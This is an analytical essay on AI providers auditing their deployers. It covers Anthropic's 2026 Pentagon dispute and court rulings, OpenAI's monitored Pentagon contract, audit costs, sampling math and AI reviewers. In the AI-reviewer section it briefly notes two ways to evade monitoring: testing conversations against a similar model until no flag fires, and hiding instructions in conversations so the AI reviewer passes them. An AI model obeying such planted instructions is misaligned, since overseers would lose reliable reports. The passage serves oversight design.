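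Replacing a model is quick when staff use it as a chat assistant and slow when engineers have built it into other systems. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Both examples come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. One company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration.

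But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and trade associations told the court that contractors would have to re-engineer their products. The agencies that acted within days may also have gone without an assistant for a while, which is easier than replacing one.

Businesses that are free to switch suppliers don't seem to do so often. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The figures are old for this industry, and they don't prove that switching is hard, since a satisfied customer has no reason to try.

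The balance of losses differs between types of customer.

| Customer | What it loses if cut off | What the provider loses | Its way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small application builder | Its whole product, until it reconnects | Little revenue | Another company's model |
| Large enterprise | Some internal tools and products | A large contract | A second supplier, which it may already use |
| Reseller | Part of its catalogue | Every customer that buys through it | The rival models it already sells |
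| Government | Tools built into its operations | The contract, and whatever else the government can take away | Other suppliers, or the law |

A small builder such as the chat firm has the most to lose from being cut off, but it may also be the quickest to switch providers because it has only one product to reconnect. FoloToy seems to have found another platform soon after OpenAI cut it off.

A large enterprise has more systems to change, as Mars did when Oracle threatened to end its licence. An enterprise that already pays for two companies' models could switch more easily than Mars could, though it would still have to retest any system it moved.

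No provider could easily threaten its main reseller. Anthropic depends so heavily on sales through Amazon and Google that cutting off either would badly damage its own business. It could more plausibly ask Amazon to suspend one deployer. That would do little harm to either company, but Amazon would have to agree that the breach was real, and Amazon may hold the only logs.

### Customers that providers have cut off

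Providers cut customers off, sometimes within days. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI banned the use of its models for political campaigning. Delphi took the bot down. As with FoloToy, the product was public, so anyone could see the breach.

Other cut-offs had commercial or geopolitical motives. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, and it promoted Google's model to its users. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms in using Claude.

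Anthropic gave up much more money in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. So a provider will sometimes accept a large loss on principle. But Anthropic could identify those customers from ownership records, without learning how they used the model. None of these cases involves a large customer that failed to provide a safeguard it had promised.

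### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute between a provider and a large customer over a usage policy is Anthropic's with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

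Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected those bans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a program that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company also told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

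In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

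On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials said an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir, a defence contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the model had been used in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account from a small news site.

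The executive's remarks matter a good deal, but the public record doesn't settle what they were. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, noted that the administrative record did not show whether the questions concerned Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

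Asking a reseller how a customer used the model is about the mildest check a provider can make, yet Michael cited Anthropic's questioning as one reason for calling the company a threat to national security. An attempt to inspect records would presumably have alarmed him more.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

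The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. But the Pentagon still needed Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying it for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. Anthropic had never threatened to cut the Pentagon off, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

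Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

A provider can lose far more in a dispute with the government than the value of the government's contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth $200 million, but it estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

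### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for appeals. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. For the next few months, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She held that it was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that the government had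 unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

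The lack of a kill switch did not persuade the majority. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This reasonably describes the power a provider keeps over a customer running its model on an isolated network, since the provider can withhold the next version even though it can't stop the copy it has delivered. That threat grows stronger as the old model becomes outdated, but it wouldn't stop misuse that was already happening.

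Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar objection. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The article quotes Henderson's complaint that the majority treats a contractor as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. An audit right makes a contractor more able to enforce its restrictions. If the ruling stands, a supplier that asks for an audit right may give the Pentagon a reason to buy elsewhere or take harsher action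 against the supplier.

The ruling left Claude excluded from Pentagon contracts, including contractors' work on them. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

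### OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon had another supplier for its classified systems within hours. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February and described it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI claimed the agreement had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

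OpenAI checks compliance differently from Anthropic. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates and can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI said this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

On paper, OpenAI is in a much stronger position than Anthropic was. Its classifiers can examine requests as they arrive, and people with clearances can discuss what the classifiers flag. But OpenAI would still see mainly what passes through the model, the same limitation a provider has with the chat firm.

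The contract's wording also makes violations hard to establish. Language added on 2 March bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it buys. Suppose an analyst uploads a list of phone locations and asks the model to find people who often meet. A classifier could flag the request but could not detect whether the phones belonged to Americans or whether the analyst meant to track them. A cleared OpenAI employee might ask, but the published terms don't oblige anyone to answer or to produce records.

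The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only if a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". To verify compliance, OpenAI would need to know what those rules required for a given weapon. OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy wouldn't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the current versions. But in the published extract, the phrase about human control has no date, and only a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons has one that clearly fixes the version.

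OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that loses contact with its base, but less so for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle receive instructions from a model in the cloud.

Amodei was harsher, calling the reported safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff on the day of the deal. The phrase is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work, because he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company and the memo was not meant for publication.

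Contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit raised a different doubt. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that one version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI said the clause came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract left it out.

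A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that answer. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. So the public can't yet tell which version is in force.

OpenAI's claim about verification could still be true even if the clause was in force, because a model that rarely refuses can still run behind classifiers that report what it does. But OpenAI would then depend more on those reports, since the model would refuse fewer requests. The papers also show how hard it is for outsiders to check a supplier's account of its own contract when much of the text is redacted.

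OpenAI's threat to terminate has the same weakness Judge Henderson identified. OpenAI runs the cloud safeguards and can update them, so it seems to have more power over the Pentagon's use than Anthropic did. If the law depends on what a supplier can do and not on its motives, any attempt to enforce a limit could expose OpenAI to the same designation that it publicly said Anthropic should not have received.

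### Should a supplier check a government's use?

The government's case starts with accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. After the D.C. Circuit's April order, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage (AFPI). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

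Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government. It defended its limits partly on technical grounds, because it had trained and tested Claude and did not think the model reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT made a similar point about the weakness of surveillance law in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). If the law has gaps, a customer who promises only to use a model lawfully could still use it for surveillance the law doesn't cover.

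The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that can interfere during an operation, for example by switching off a targeting system in the middle of a battle because a classifier misread a message. The argument is weaker against a review of the records months later, which couldn't make an operation fail. Such a review would still expose secrets, so the supplier might have to accept the findings of a cleared official outside the chain of command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general. That would give the supplier an attestation from part of the customer's own organisation, which is less than an audit right but more than Anthropic had.

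Providers are also better placed to judge some questions than others. Anthropic is better able to judge how often Claude confuses a civilian vehicle with a military one than whether a surveillance programme is legal. A provider would therefore have a stronger claim to see test results and error reports than the details of particular operations.

### How far the Pentagon case generalises

Most customers have none of the Pentagon's powers to declare a supplier a threat to national security, order other companies to avoid it or compel it to keep selling. A bank, for example, can sue a provider, complain in public and move its business. Courts would normally treat the dispute as a matter of contract and enforce the provider's rights as readily as the bank's.

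Some of the dispute had more ordinary causes. Several companies sold capable models, so the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours, and a bank can also choose among them. Anthropic's question to Palantir caused offence partly because the two companies had never publicly agreed on what Anthropic was entitled to ask. A contract that listed the permitted questions and named the person who had to answer them would make such a question routine.

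The lack of visibility carries over most directly. A hospital group could run a model on its own isolated network for good privacy reasons and promise that a doctor would check every diagnosis. The provider would have no logs to show whether the checks took place and no way to switch the model off. It could refuse to supply the next version, but it would first have to learn that the doctors had stopped checking.

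## What would auditing deployers cost, and would a provider choose to do it?

A large provider might spend about $60 million a year auditing its riskiest customers, which a company as big as Anthropic could afford. But customers that break the rules can bring in far more than that, and a provider that learns of a breach and does nothing may be easier to sue. A provider may therefore prefer not to audit, even when audits cost little.

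### A rough budget

There is no standard price for auditing how a business uses an AI model, so this estimate depends on several assumptions, including that the provider is roughly Anthropic's size.

- The provider has 300,000 business customers. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had more than that, and the number is probably much higher now. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, more than 11,900 customers pay it at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier.
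- An audit takes 200 hours at $250 an hour, or $50,000. Both figures are guesses. They allow for interviews, a comparison of the review log with payroll, and a small sample of messages.
- 2% of customers, or 6,000, use the model for something high-risk, such as crisis counselling. This is also a guess.
- An auditor works 1,800 hours a year.

| Plan | Audits a year | Cost | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
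| Every customer | 300,000 | $15 billion | 33,000 |
| Every customer paying $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $595 million | 1,300 |
| A random 1% of all customers | 3,000 | $150 million | 330 |
| Every high-risk customer | 6,000 | $300 million | 670 |
| A random 21% of high-risk customers | 1,260 | $63 million | 140 |

Auditing every customer would be unreasonably expensive. If the third-quarter figure reported by the Financial Times is right, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and the audits would cost nearly half of that. Many small customers also pay far less in a year than auditing them would cost.

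Auditing a random 1% of deployers is affordable but would deter almost nobody. At that rate, the chat firm in the earlier example would save $200,000 by closing its night desk and would expect to lose only $10,000.

A random sample is more useful for measuring how many customers break the rules. If 3,000 audits found a breach at 5% of customers, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points either way. With 300 audits, which would cost $15 million, the margin would be about 2.5 points. That is probably accurate enough to decide whether the provider has a problem.

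The last plan applies the 21% audit rate that kept the chat firm honest, but only to customers whose failures could seriously hurt people. Its cost depends heavily on the guess about how many such customers there are. Each extra 1% of customers counted as high-risk would add about $32 million a year.

The total cost depends just as much on the price of each audit. At the $15,000 that Delve originally charged for its disputed SOC 2 reports, the high-risk plan would cost about $19 million. These figures exclude the customers' own time, which could be expensive, judging by software audits.

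### How many conversations an auditor must read

An auditor can check the chat firm's review log by computer, matching every flagged message to a review. But some breaches appear only in the conversations. Suppose the firm promised that its app would never discourage a user from seeing a doctor, but the app does so once in 10,000 conversations.

Let r be the share of conversations that contain a breach, and n the number that the auditor reads, chosen at random. The chance that any one conversation is clean is 1 − r, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, this must be no more than 5%:

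(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

When r is 0.0001, n is 29,956. For small r, n is roughly 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − r is about −r. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

Reading 30,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours. If the readers were clinicians paid $100 an hour, the reading would cost $150,000, three times the assumed price of the whole audit. An auditor who spent all 200 hours reading would read 4,000 conversations and have only a 33% chance of seeing a breach.

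The formula assumes that the auditor draws from a very large number of conversations. If the chat firm's 200,000 messages a month made up 40,000 conversations, four of those conversations would contain a breach. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor would need to read about 21,000 conversations, which is still more than half of the month's total.

Readers also miss some breaches. If they recognised only 80% of the breaches they saw, the figure of 30,000 would rise to about 37,500.

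The auditor can read far fewer conversations by sampling where breaches are likely. If one in 100 late-night conversations about medication contained a breach, reading 299 of them would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the auditor guesses correctly where the breaches are, and the auditor learns little about the rest of the service.

### Using AI to read them

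An AI reviewer could read all 40,000 conversations. Suppose it costs one cent per conversation, catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. It would then cost $400 and flag about 404 conversations, three or four of which would contain real breaches. Clinicians could read the flagged conversations in about 20 hours, for $2,000. The total would be $2,400, compared with $105,000 for people to read 21,000 conversations.

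Most of the remaining cost comes from false alarms. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of clean conversations instead of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 2,000 of these conversations, which would cost $10,000. An auditor who trusted the flags without the clinicians' review would accuse the firm of hundreds of breaches it had not committed.

Missed breaches are a more serious problem because an AI reviewer tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. If it doesn't recognise the slang that teenagers use for an overdose, it may miss all four breaches, and running it again won't help. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly catch at least one. People can discover such a gap only by reading conversations that the AI passed, and if the missed breaches are rare, they will again have to read tens of thousands.

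The risk is greater if the AI reviewer and the firm's crisis filter run on the same model, since both may miss the same messages. A dishonest customer could also test its conversations against a similar model until nothing triggered a flag, or hide instructions in them for the reviewer to pass them.

Auditors may have little choice but to use AI reviewers for agents. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The company wants Claude to work on assignments that last for weeks, and nobody could read the record of such an assignment in three minutes.

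### What a provider gains by looking

A provider that finds a breach early may prevent a death, as well as the lawsuit and bad publicity that would follow. But the deployer would bear much of the reputational damage.

Insurance could give the provider a stronger reason to audit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover, and that contractual limits on liability may not hold. An insurer might therefore offer cheaper or broader cover to a provider that inspects its riskiest customers. One precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which in 1866 began inspecting the boilers it insured. An insurer also has less of a conflict of interest than the provider, because it pays for accidents and earns nothing from the deployer's use of the model.

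Anthropic also has more freedom than most companies to spend money on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This duty would help its directors defend an audit programme to shareholders, but it doesn't oblige them to start one.

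### Can a provider be liable for what a deployer does?

Courts have only begun to decide when the supplier of an AI model is liable for another company's product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot on the app and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google proceed, including a claim that it had supplied a component of a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable.

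Google had closer ties to Character.AI than an ordinary supplier would. Character.AI's founders had developed their technology at Google, which later rehired them and licensed the company's models. A provider whose only tie to Character.AI was selling it API access would have a better defence.

Software suppliers can also face claims over their customers' decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, alleging discrimination. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

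European law will make claims against suppliers easier. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the component's maker can be liable along with the product's maker. A model might count as a defective component if it gave dangerous advice, but probably not if the harm came from the chat firm's missing night shift, because nothing would be wrong with the model.

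Auditing could increase a provider's liability. American courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. A provider that inspected the crisis filter and told the firm how to change it would look more like a participant. The Florida case also included a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires proof that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing, and an audit report could prove that a provider knew.

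An inspector can also be liable for inspecting badly. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld damages against an insurer that had inspected a building site for safety before a hoist there fell and killed workers. The insurer did not have to inspect the site, but the court held that once it did, it had to take reasonable care.

Ignorance is not a complete defence, though. In a negligence case, a court may consider what the provider should have known, and a provider that had ignored complaints about the chat firm would look worse for not having checked. The provider would be in the worst position if it found a breach and kept selling to the firm, so a provider that expects to keep selling anyway has a legal reason not to audit.

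### What a provider loses by looking

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least 25 times the cost of the high-risk audit plan. The company warned investors that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

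The estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as safety rules, and it counts all of a customer's spending, not just the part that broke the rules. Some of these customers may already have lost access. Even so, Anthropic could identify this much rule-breaking without contractual audit rights. For these customers, enforcement depends more on Anthropic's willingness to act than on better detection.

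The loss from dropping a customer also depends on whether the provider has computing power to spare. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing capacity while its customers can leave at any time. One equipment lease commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years. If a customer leaves and the machines sit idle, Anthropic loses that customer's payments and saves very little. But it has also said that it sometimes wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply. In those periods it could sell the freed capacity to another customer, so enforcing the rules would cost it much less.

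Revenue is also concentrated. Dina reports that Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue over the nine months, which works out at more than $1.6 billion each on average. A provider would hesitate to audit customers that large.

Privacy law is another obstacle. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf may use it only as the customer instructs. A provider that read the chat firm's transcripts to enforce its own usage policy would probably be using them for its own purposes. It would then need a separate legal basis for reading people's health information.

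Customers may also worry about revealing how their business works to a possible competitor. The chat firm's instructions to the model, its filter settings and its staffing costs would be useful to a provider planning its own mental-health service. The firm would find it hard to check a promise not to misuse this information, because it couldn't inspect the provider's product plans.

### How European companies audit their suppliers

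Article 28 of the GDPR gives European businesses the right to audit suppliers that handle personal data for them. Banks and insurers have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial company and its regulators "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and the supplier must cooperate with inspections. A European bank that relied on a model for such a function could inspect the model's provider, but DORA would not give the provider a right to inspect the bank.

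A large cloud company can't show thousands of customers around its data centres, and many visits would put other customers' data at risk. Cloud companies therefore hire outside auditors to examine their systems, then give every customer the same reports and certificates. The GDPR lets approved certifications count as evidence of compliance. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other customers.

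European financial regulators accept such certificates, but for critical functions they don't let financial companies rely on them alone indefinitely. They also allow pooled audits, in which several customers inspect a supplier together. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started with other financial companies, has audited cloud companies including Microsoft and Google this way. Members share the work, and the cloud company doesn't have to answer the same questions separately for each of them.

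This works because a cloud company protects every bank's data with largely the same systems. Deployers have much less in common. A provider would learn nothing about a hospital's diagnostic tool from auditing the chat firm's review desk, so it can't replace thousands of audits with one. But several organizations may want the same deployer audited. The chat firm might use models from three providers and sell its service to a university, and all four could rely on a single audit.

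### Inspectors inside AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the two companies' work in some depth. The terms show which protections a company asks for when it is the one being inspected.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess.

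METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto publication. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

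OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo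 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

More detail is public about the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and some internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

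Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

These arrangements are voluntary and new, and OpenAI's assessors have only just begun. But the arrangements weaken the argument that a technology company's secrets make inspection impossible, since the developers' secrets are at least as valuable as the chat firm's. They also suggest that deployers would ask for concessions in return, such as a say over who inspects them and the right to remove confidential details from the report.

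Auditors may also want protection from liability. Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. If auditors of deployers demanded similar protection, the provider would take on a risk that the $50,000 price does not include.

### Designs that would make auditing easier to choose

A provider could start by sorting customers into risk tiers, using their sign-up answers and its own monitoring. Customers would have a reason to describe their use as harmless, so the provider would also need to spot-check the low-risk tier. Suppose it made 300 short checks a year at $5,000 each, for $1.5 million. If none found a high-risk use, the provider could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 1% of the low-risk tier belonged in the high-risk tier. But 1% of 294,000 customers is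 nearly 3,000, half as many as are in the high-risk tier.

If an outsider drew the names of the high-risk customers to audit, the provider could truthfully tell a big customer that it had not chosen whom to audit. The outsider would need some way to check that the provider's list of high-risk customers was complete, such as comparing it with billing records.

Charging customers for audits that find serious breaches would recover little of the provider's costs. If a tenth of the 1,260 audits found such breaches, the provider would recover $6.3 million of the $63 million it spends on audits. The charge would also slightly increase the provider's incentive to audit, which in the earlier inspection game would lower the share of customers in breach from 25% to about 22%. The auditor's fee should be the same whatever the result, so that the auditor doesn't profit from finding breaches.

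Independent auditors who report only a pass or a fail would help protect both privacy and trade secrets, because the auditor, not the provider, would see the chat firm's transcripts and filter settings. But a pass alone would not show how thoroughly the auditor checked. A better report would also state the tests and sample sizes, and allow a third result, "could not determine", for cases where the firm withheld records. METR's table of removed evidence served a similar purpose.

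To give a pass, an auditor also needs a precise claim to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anybody could verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, where even the methods of measurement are unsettled. A promise to open every flagged message within 15 minutes is much easier to test, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" is not, so a provider that wanted pass-or-fail audits would first have to rewrite parts of its usage policy.

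A failed check would still give the provider knowledge that a court could later hold against it. The contract could deal with this by fixing the response in advance. For instance, the firm might have 14 days to reopen its night desk and pass a second check, or lose access automatically. The provider would then have less opportunity to quietly keep selling after finding a breach.

Providers could also share audits. If three of them each paid $50,000 to inspect the chat firm, they would spend $150,000 in total, and the firm's staff would have to go through three audits. One audit that covered all three usage policies might cost $60,000, or $20,000 per provider. If every high-risk customer were shared by three providers, which is unlikely, the high-risk plan would cost each provider about $25 million a year instead of $63 million.

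A shared audit would also make it harder for the chat firm to escape a bad result by switching models, since the other providers would already know the result. But rival providers that jointly refused to supply a customer could face a boycott claim under competition law, so each would have to decide for itself how to respond to a failed audit.
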